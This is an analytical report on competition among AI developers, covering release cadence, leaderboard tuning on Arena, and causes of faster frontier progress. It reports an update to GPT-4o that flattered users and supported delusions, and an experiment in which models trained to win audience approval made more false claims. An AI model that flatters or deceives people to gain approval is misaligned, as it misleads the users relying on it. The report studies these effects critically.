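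Nobody has measured how much of an advantage AI developers gain by releasing a model first. ChatGPT's early success with consumers suggests a large one, but Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in adoption among American businesses. Developers can release a model early and replace it a month later, so they lose less by going first than firms in Qi's game, which release only once.

### How often developers release models

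Segreto collected the launch dates of 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Together, the seven released a flagship every 38 days on average in 2023, every 29 days in 2024, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in the first half of 2026.

Other counts differ widely, even for a single company. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) includes only new flagships and major versions. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* includes every variant. Segreto is in between, treating a family of models launched on the same day as a single release.

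| Count | Period | OpenAI's average gap | Anthropic's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | Year to June 2026 | 73 days | 61 days |
| Segreto | January to July 2026 | 35 days | 29 days |
| LM Market Cap | 180 days to autumn 2026 | 4 days | 9 days |

The SwiftAlerts figures come from its annual totals of five releases for OpenAI and six for Anthropic. OpenAI releases models more slowly than Anthropic by the first two counts but more than twice as fast by the third, probably because it sells more variants of each model.

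The date of a release can be ambiguous. Google announced Bard 43 days before opening it to the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's customers could use Kimi K3 online the day it was announced but had to wait eleven more days to download it. The paper recommends recording these dates separately. Researchers also disagree about which models count as frontier models. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both write that Meta hadn't released one since April 2025, although it had introduced Muse Spark in April 2026.

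Counts that combine several developers can mislead in another way. Suppose each developer releases a model exactly every 60 days, starting on a random date. If n developers do this, the average gap between one launch and the next is 60/n days. For two or more developers, the median gap is

60 × (1 − 2^(−1/(n − 1)))

| Developers counted | Average gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 60 days |
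| 2 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 4 | 15 days | 12.4 days |
| 8 | 7.5 days | 5.7 days |

With eight developers, somebody launches a model about once a week, even though no company has sped up. LLMReference's *The LLM market, this week* (2026) counts 147 launches by 71 developers in 30 days, or nearly five a day.

Segreto thinks the shrinking gap across the industry is largely an effect of this kind, but his own figures suggest that faster releases matter about as much. OpenAI's average gap between flagship releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 29. These two companies account for about half of the increase in the annual rate of flagship releases over that period. The other five developers, some of them new to the frontier, account for the rest.

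Only some developers have sped up their releases. SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic roughly tripled its annual release rate and OpenAI more than doubled its own, while DeepSeek kept a steady pace. Google's rate was flat until it released several models in the spring of 2026. Segreto, however, found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026.

All these companies compete, so rivalry alone can't explain why only some of them sped up. SwiftAlerts mentions larger budgets, better management and help from AI in building the next model. Segreto adds that developers stopped saving up improvements for an annual flagship and began to sell them as each was ready. They can make that change only once, so he doubts that the gaps between releases will keep halving.

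Customers may wait longer for a noticeable improvement than these counts suggest. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), the typical developer took between 2.5 and 3.3 months to beat its own best score on a benchmark, depending on the ability tested. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic and 3.6 for Google. These figures combine results from several years, so they can't show whether improvements have become more frequent.

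Frequent launches also make it easy to mistake coincidence for a response. At the pace of early 2026, there was roughly an even chance that one of the other six developers would release a flagship within eight days of an Anthropic launch, even if no developer was reacting to another. A launch soon after a rival's is therefore weak evidence of a response unless something else, such as a change of plan, connects the two.

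Segreto's figures allow a rough check on whether launches cluster. If launches were timed at random, the median gap between them would be about 69% of the average gap, or 5.5 days in 2026. Clustering would lower the median by creating many short gaps and a few long ones. The actual median was 7 days. With so few launches, the difference could be due to chance, but the figures don't support the idea that flagship launches cluster.

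### Do developers keep finished models in reserve?

Some commentators suspect that American developers keep trained models ready and release them when a rival gets ahead. Taboga considers whether this happened in July 2026 and concludes that the order of events fits but no public evidence confirms it.

Developers sometimes have finished models that customers can't yet use. Anthropic had Claude for about a year before its public launch, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections. In all three cases the developer said it needed the time for safety work, which is a different reason from waiting for a rival to move.

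A company that releases models frequently will have trained models awaiting release even if it never deliberately holds any back. Suppose it launches a model every 30 days and needs 60 days after training to test each one and prepare it for customers. It will then have two trained models in preparation at any time. When a rival launches something, the company may release its next model soon afterward, either because it was already due or because the company shortened the remaining checks. Outsiders can't distinguish this from the release of a model deliberately held in reserve.

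Delaying a release can also shorten a developer's time in the lead. The Decoder reports that, according to Epoch AI, the lead on its index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A developer that held back a leading model for three weeks could lose nearly half of its time in first place. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, suggests the lead changed even faster on another index, where the average gap between new leaders was 16 days at the end of 2025 and 28 days in July 2026.

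A developer that leads its rivals loses less by delaying a release, because its new model would mostly take sales from its own older one. It may also want to avoid showing rivals what is possible, or lack the chips to serve another large model. Holding back a finished model therefore makes the most sense for a developer with a comfortable lead, which few have had since GPT-4.

Launch plans written before a rival's move would be the best evidence of whether that move changed a release date. Reporters learned of earlier plans for ChatGPT and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seems to have brought forward a release it had already planned in both cases. OpenAI released o3-mini on a schedule it had announced before R1 came out. OpenAI does not appear to have finished any of the three and then waited for a rival to move before releasing it.

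For most other launches, outsiders don't know when training ended. TecAdmin lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, the point where its training data stop. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, so training could have ended at almost any time between those dates.

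## Which abilities competition improves, and which it only appears to improve

A developer that launches a model in response to a rival's wants it to win the comparisons that customers and reporters look at. It can do this by making the model better at work people need or by tuning it to the comparison itself. Both raise the published score, and most of the evidence on what competition improves comes from published scores.

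### A contest over several abilities

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, the computer scientists Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen describe AI development as a contest. Each developer divides its spending among abilities such as coding, mathematics and writing, and tries to beat its rivals as often as possible without spending too much. Developer i's payoff is

uᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(Σₖ xᵢₖ)

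There are N developers, and j runs over developer i's N − 1 rivals. θᵢₖ is how good developer i's model is at ability k, and σ turns its lead over a rival into a chance of winning, as the Elo formula does. The weight wₖ is the importance of ability k in the comparison, and the weights add up to 1. The last term is the cost of all the developer's spending, where xᵢₖ is the amount it spends on ability k.

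Developers differ in how well they turn spending into ability. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two abilities that count equally, say coding and writing. One is four times as good at improving coding, and the other at improving writing. With the costs in the example, each spends only on its speciality, and neither could do better by changing its plan alone. Each wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its own field and a third in the other's, so both win half overall.

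Two developers that each win half the customers by improving their models would also win half each if neither spent anything. Rivalry makes them pay for improvements that leave neither ahead, although customers end up with two better models. This argument assumes that developers care only about beating each other. Real developers also gain from better models because people buy more AI as it becomes more useful.

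Two developers with the same strengths can end up with identical models. If a leaderboard gives coding more weight, all the developers on it have more reason to spend on coding, whether or not their customers need it.

### Catching up on Arena

To see what developers did, Raman and colleagues used ratings from Arena, the voting leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra called LMSYS. The ratings cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Arena rates models in 28 categories, and the team used the eight with consistent data: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, long queries, multi-turn conversations, and requests in English. They also used daily OpenRouter traffic from January 2025 onwards.

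Some developers kept distinct strengths or weaknesses throughout. After allowing for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, the team found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were either above the expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was always weaker in English than its overall level would suggest, and Cohere was always stronger in creative writing. The other 75 moved between above and below. Specialisation grew at first and then declined, but developers' profiles didn't all become alike.

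Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each time a developer's best-rated model changed, the team compared the developer's improvement in each category with its earlier gap to the best rival. Across 106 such releases by 12 developers, they estimated that a gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement, a *catch-up coefficient* of 0.48. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. It was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for those in 2026.

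Suppose a developer trails the best rival by 50 points in coding, which gives it a 43% chance of winning a vote. At the average rate, its next release closes 0.48 × 50 = 24 points of that gap. If the rival doesn't improve, the developer then trails by 26 points and has a 46% chance. A second release would cut the gap to about 14 points and a third to 7.

But rivals usually keep improving too. If the leader gains 12 points between the developer's releases, the gap settles at 25 points just before each release and 13 just after, and the developer never catches up. Even this is simplified, because the estimate accounts for each developer's usual rate of improvement in a category, so the coefficient predicts how much more a developer gains when its gap is larger, not its total gain.

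### Luck, weakness and strong rivals

Part of this pattern could be luck. Suppose a model's true score in mathematics is 1,400 and the best rival's is 1,430, but a run of unlucky votes puts the model at 1,385. The gap looks like 45 points instead of 30. If the developer then releases a model that is no better, and this time the votes reflect its true score, the gap shrinks to 30 and the developer seems to have caught up by 15 points. Statisticians call this tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually bad one *regression to the mean*.

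Raman and colleagues checked in two ways whether luck in the voting could explain the result. First, they corrected for the uncertainty that Arena publishes with its ratings, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. Second, they randomly split 116,257 votes from April to July 2025 into halves and rated the same models on each half. The models hadn't changed, so any catching up between the halves had to be luck. This test produced a coefficient of about 0.10, roughly a fifth of the one for real releases. These votes covered only three of the eight categories, but luck seems too weak to explain the whole result.

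The check doesn't account for luck in training. A developer may produce one model that really is worse at mathematics than its usual models, then return to its usual level. The method could also exaggerate catching up, because it measures each developer against its own average over about nine releases. If one release falls below that average, others must be above it, so some catching up would appear even if each release only added a random improvement to the one before.

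A gap can be large because the developer's own model is weak or because its rival is unusually strong. When the team separated the two, only the weakness of the developer's own model clearly mattered. If the developer's old model scored 10 points lower, its new one scored only 3.6 points lower, so the developer made up 6.4 points of the difference. If the best rival scored 10 points higher, the new model's expected score was 0.8 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

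This fits poorly with the simple idea that a strong rival pushes a developer to improve, since the new model should then score higher when the rival does. A developer without rivals would probably also make its biggest gains in its weakest areas, where it hasn't yet used up the easy improvements. However, the margin of error allows for up to 1.5 points of extra improvement per 10 points of rival strength. Rivalry could also raise spending on every ability at once, which would mostly not show up in a comparison between categories.

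Raman and colleagues don't claim that rivalry or leaderboards caused any of these changes. Competition and model development change together, so they couldn't separate cause from effect.

### A crowded top

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-ranked model on Arena and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. If the list of models grew, some of this narrowing would have happened without any catching up, because a longer list usually has more entries near the top. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold.

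Customers also spread their use more widely across developers, which fits the shifting market shares in Demirer and colleagues' data. Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, which equals four when four developers have equal shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the tokens. That is a generous definition of "near the top", since the leader would beat a model 150 points behind in about 70% of votes.

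Customers have more good models to choose from, with some lasting differences between them. But when many models have similar scores, a few extra points can move a model up several places on a leaderboard, which gives developers more reason to tune their models to that leaderboard.

### Private tests and public rankings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers could get extra points on Arena, using records of 2 million votes and data on 243 models up to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in the result, which they disclosed. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in votes less often than its rivals.

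"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of the year. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. Arena also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

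Private testing could explain some rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have taken first place twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

Reporting only the best of several scores raises the result even when all the versions are equally good. The ratings in the team's own tests had a margin of error of about ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. If these errors are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two equally good versions will score about 6 points above its true level on average. The top scorer of ten will be about 15 points too high, and the top scorer of 27 about 20.

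The team tried this on Arena. Two identical copies of one small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be luck, and a developer allowed to hide the lower score can benefit from it. The team's simulations are harder to rely on, because the paper gives the gain as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 from 10 in another.

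Luck of this kind fades as more people vote on the published model. Raman and colleagues counted a new model only if it had ratings from at least 56 days after release, so luck at launch probably explains little of their catch-up coefficient. But a version that suits the tastes of Arena's voters will keep its advantage.

Developers can also learn from users' requests to Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open models together received 30%. The data help because requests recur. About 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

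To estimate how much this access helps, the team trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, which uses an AI model to judge responses to 500 difficult Arena requests.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
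| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The improvement was real, because real people ask these questions and ArenaHard's rankings closely match their votes. But a customer who wanted the general knowledge that MMLU tests would have gained nothing. A developer that trails in Arena's mathematics category could use the same method to catch up in Raman and colleagues' data, by training on more of the mathematics questions that Arena's users ask.

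### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Arena's voters judge an answer soon after they read it, and so do people who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to make its personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

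The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given immediate thumbs-up signals too much influence in training. The company said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is good evidence that a developer can make a product worse by training it to please people in the moment, but weak evidence about competition, because a monopolist training on the same signals could make the same mistake. Competition may increase the temptation to please users, since a subscriber who enjoys talking to ChatGPT has less reason to try Claude or Gemini.

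Complaints ended the episode within days, but the flattery was easy to notice. A model that flattered people a little less might have kept them happy and stayed in service.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a controlled experiment on what happens when a model learns to win people over. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

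For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 people with different biographies, who gave their thoughts on both messages and chose one. In the simpler form of training, the writing model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other form, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the results of the second form of training. "False claims" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

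| Task and model | Votes won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% of messages with Qwen and from 23% to 25% with Llama.

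The paper's summary makes some of these changes sound larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is for Qwen's social-media posts, where training added about 32 posts containing disinformation per 1,024. In sales, training added only three or four misleading pitches per 1,024. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different forms of training.

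Deception and votes also didn't reliably rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra votes, while Llama's social-media posts became more accurate and won more votes.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more votes, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

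Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is almost exactly the simulated result. However, they also judged only the text. Customers in a real market can check a claim, return a product or warn others, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the deception.

The experiment also involves less competition than its title suggests. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and no rival changed its behaviour in response. The experiment shows what can happen when a model learns from approval, whether or not its owner has competitors. Competition would make the problem worse if it led more firms to train models this way or to spend less time checking the results. Developers can limit this kind of training among their own customers. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages,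 the company's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable block for sales or social media.

### How to tell a real gain from a tuned score

A real gain should also appear on tasks that the developer couldn't have prepared for. A buyer can keep a private set of its own past work, such as bugs it has fixed or contracts its lawyers have reviewed, and test each new model on it. If a model rises 30 points on Arena but does no better on these tasks, it has probably improved at something this buyer doesn't need.

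The buyer's set of test tasks has to be fairly large. If one model completes 70 of 100 tasks and another completes 76, luck could easily explain the difference. The buyer would need about 400 tasks to be reasonably confident that a difference of that size is real, or fewer if it compared the models task by task.

The buyer should also check that the model with the high score is the one on sale. Matching the name isn't enough, because a model can be updated under the same name. OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o by May 2025 (Willison, 2025). A researcher using a leaderboard would want to know how many versions the developer tested. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

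Close scores may only mean that a test has become too easy to separate the best models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best models on a coding test were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, but 9.1 points apart on a test of graduate-level science. Most of these scores came from the developers, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a buyer who looked only at the coding test could have thought these models were nearly equal.

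Secret questions make it harder to train for a test, but they don't guarantee that the test measures what customers want. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Replacing public tests with private ones brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests, but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation can't show how often this happens in real markets, and its designers present it as a source of ideas to test.

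Some faults appear only after a customer has relied on an answer for a while. A software firm can record whether an agent's code passed its tests on the first day and how much of it the firm had to rewrite within a month. A shop that uses AI to write sales pitches can count returns as well as sales, because a customer who was wrongly told that a watch case is silicone will discover the mistake only when the case arrives.

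## Whether rivalry speeds up progress at the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from nearly 40 benchmarks, is probably the best public record of how fast the frontier moves, because a developer can tune its models to one benchmark more easily than to dozens. The index began to rise faster at about the time GPT-4 lost its place as the leading model. That is what one would expect if rivalry speeds up research, but several other things changed in the same period.

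### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI took the best score that any model had reached at each date between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two connected straight lines to these scores. The fit was best with the lines meeting at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace seems to have lasted.

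The date of the break is very uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, to August 2024. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, and it reports that the researchers who developed the method acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that work and took part in it.

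Epoch's scores also make it possible to work out which developer led at any time.

| Leading developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Its best score by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | 125.8 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 126.6 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 45 | 128.3 |
| Google | 24 May 2024 | 111 | 132.3 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 209 | 142.3 |
| Google | 9 April 2025 | 7 | 144.0 |
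| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 150.3 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Still ahead when the data end | 154.0 |

The top score didn't move during GPT-4's year alone at the top, then rose by 28 points in the 21 months after Anthropic took the lead. This looks like strong evidence that rivalry speeds up progress, although the index can't show what OpenAI had in its laboratory during that year. OpenAI also improved GPT-4 in the meantime. METR's rough estimates of its time horizon are 5.4 minutes for the original version and 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version.

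The table also fits badly with the idea that progress is fastest when developers keep overtaking each other. OpenAI led for all but a week between September 2024 and November 2025, while the top score climbed from 132 to 150. By the end of 2025, the lead had passed to a different model 12 times since GPT-4 but to a different developer only seven times, as new OpenAI models often overtook the company's earlier ones.

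OpenAI's leads were sometimes wide. When it released o1 in December 2024, the best rival in Epoch's data was 8 points behind, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023. But rivals were now catching up faster, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days. OpenAI may have worked harder because it expected rivals to catch up quickly, even while it was comfortably ahead.

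### Reasoning models

Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If the new method caused the acceleration, each developer's progress should speed up when it adopts the method, and progress on models without it shouldn't. Rivalry should instead affect all kinds of models and all the developers competing for the same customers.

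The evidence mostly favours reasoning methods as the explanation for the faster progress. According to Epoch, models that don't reason have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024, which is slower than the frontier as a whole improved before progress sped up. Some of this slowdown could be due to neglect, since developers put their best researchers on reasoning once they saw that it worked.

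Developers also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic faced much the same competition as OpenAI in 2024, so rivalry alone can't explain why OpenAI sped up a year earlier.

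Part of the rise in OpenAI's scores looks like a one-off jump. Its best score rose by 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, by 13 in the next four and a half months, and by about 10 in the year after that. A new method would produce this pattern if it brought a large gain at first and smaller ones later.

Competition could still have led OpenAI to look for a new method. Reuters reported on its reasoning project, then called Q\*, in November 2023, when GPT-4 was still well ahead of every other model, but OpenAI already knew that Google was training Gemini. Competition probably did more to spread the method. The timing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that Anthropic turned to reasoning sooner because OpenAI had shown that it worked.

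### More computing power

Under the usual scaling laws, performance rises by about the same amount each time a developer multiplies training compute by ten. If training compute grows 4.1-fold every year, the long-run rate that Korinek and Vipra report, performance should improve by the same amount every year. Growth in compute can explain the sudden change of pace in 2024 only if that growth sped up.

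That may have happened in a way that training figures don't show. Reasoning models use extra computing each time they answer a question, so developers began to spend more on generating answers as well as on training. The two explanations overlap here, and to separate them a researcher would need to compare reasoning models that use different amounts of computing per answer.

### AI that helps with AI research

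If AI assistance is speeding up progress, the speedup should begin only once AI tools are good enough to help researchers, and progress should keep accelerating as the tools improve. This rules out AI assistance as the main cause of the 2024 break. In an experiment by METR (2026), early-2025 tools made open-source programmers take 19% longer to complete their tasks. When some of the same programmers took part again later, METR estimated that AI cut the time by 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. The later estimate probably understates the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out.

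In a May 2026 survey by METR, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR has reason to doubt the size of these estimates, because people in its earlier experiments misjudged their own speed.

A July 2026 analysis published by METR starts from an eightfold increase in the code written at Anthropic. If programming took up a share β of researchers' time and their output of code rises by a factor M, one standard economic formula gives an increase in their total output of

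M^β

If a team spends half its time on programming and writes eight times as much code, its total output would grow by an estimated factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. Even then, the team won't make 2.8 times as much progress if its experiments have to wait for chips.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, so they could study internal progress as well as launch dates. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025,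 with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and it found that AI still couldn't do the most important parts of model training on its own.

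When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to get the full benefit of reasoning. dprkay's *Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well.

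Anthropic accelerated much more than its competitors, which AI assistance and late adoption of reasoning explain more easily than increasing rivalry does. But neither explains why Anthropic put so many resources into automating its research. Its warning to investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals suggests that competition was one reason.

### How much of the frontier compute explains

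Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers know something their rivals don't or merely train on more chips. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated the computing used to train each one. They then fitted

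ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The other terms account for the model's release period (δ), its developer (ν) and anything else particular to the model (ε). The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score, which stops the formula from predicting scores above 100%.

The team estimated β at 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Techniques that spread across the industry had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5 over the period. Some developers also got far more out of their compute than others, which is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title, but these advantages mattered most for small, efficient models.

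To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best models from the earliest and latest parts of their data. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%.

| Source of the change | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Techniques shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Other features of the model | −1.3 |
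| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

The estimated gain from compute alone is larger than the total improvement, because GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its size, release date and developer. The team concludes that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

That share is probably too high. The comparison starts with Llama 2, which wasn't the best model of its time. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and scores 12 points higher on Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2, but closer to 190 times as much as GPT-4, based on Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4. Much of the growth in compute in this comparison is therefore the difference between Meta's budget and OpenAI's.

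The effect of compute also looks weaker among the most relevant models, the large ones from major developers, where β falls from 0.79 to 0.47. With that value, the 5,000-fold increase would account for about 70% of the improvement. This estimate rests on only 61 models, and the compute figures for many closed models are estimates by outsiders. Excluding the most doubtful of those figures didn't change the main finding, but it also removed some of the largest models.

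Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because nobody had data on the computing those models use to answer questions. GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1 and scores 5 points below it on Epoch's index, so it was at the frontier only among non-reasoning models. The study is good evidence that compute drove most of the progress in non-reasoning models, but it provides little evidence about what changed in 2024, when a different way of training and using models raised the frontier.

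Even a perfect estimate of compute's share of progress wouldn't settle whether rivalry matters, because developers may be buying chips in response to their rivals.

### From revenue to chips and back

A developer with a better model earns more revenue. It can spend the money on chips, or use its growth to persuade investors to pay for them, and then train a still better model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026.

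Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This was 55% of its revenue for the period and nearly twice its entire revenue for 2025. Some of that money went to answering customers' requests, which brings in revenue but doesn't train the next model.

Total revenue growth can speed up even if no developer's growth does. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. If those rates stayed at 3.5 and 10, the two companies' combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in a year that Anthropic started with a tenth of it, and 6.8-fold in a year that it started with half. Anthropic's rising share of revenue could explain most of the apparent acceleration.

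A monopolist would have the same loop. It would probably charge more and keep a larger margin on each token, although it would sell fewer. It could also spend all its research money on one training run, whereas competing firms each pay for their own. Rivalry pushes prices down and splits the revenue, so it speeds up the loop only if developers reinvest a much larger share of what they earn in response, or if investors give them more money because they fear backing the firm that falls behind.

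A second large seller may have brought in money that a single seller wouldn't have. About half of the American businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, and some of them presumably bought Claude for work they wouldn't have given to ChatGPT. But OpenAI might eventually have built a product for that work even without a rival.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who advised the White House in 2025, argues that a new model earns high margins only briefly. A made-up example shows how this could either encourage or discourage a developer from building a new model. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a rival matches it, and $20 million a month after that. A developer whose current model has already been overtaken would earn an extra $180 million a month by replacing it, for as long as the new lead lasts.

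| Length of the new lead | Extra profit | Left after development costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $360 million | −$640 million |
| 6 months | $1,080 million | $80 million |
| 12 months | $2,160 million | $1,160 million |

Now suppose no rival has caught up. The old model still earns $200 million a month, and a better one would earn $250 million. The developer would gain only $50 million a month and need 20 months to recover its costs, so it has much less reason to hurry. But if leads last less than about five and a half months, no developer in this example recovers the cost of a new model.

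Leads on Epoch's index are often shorter than that. But a developer doesn't lose its margin as soon as a rival scores higher, because many customers stay, and some value strengths the index doesn't measure. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 suggests that high margins last long enough to be worth pursuing. A better test of Ball's argument would track one model's monthly profit before and after a rival matched it, but developers don't publish those figures.

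### What rivals waste

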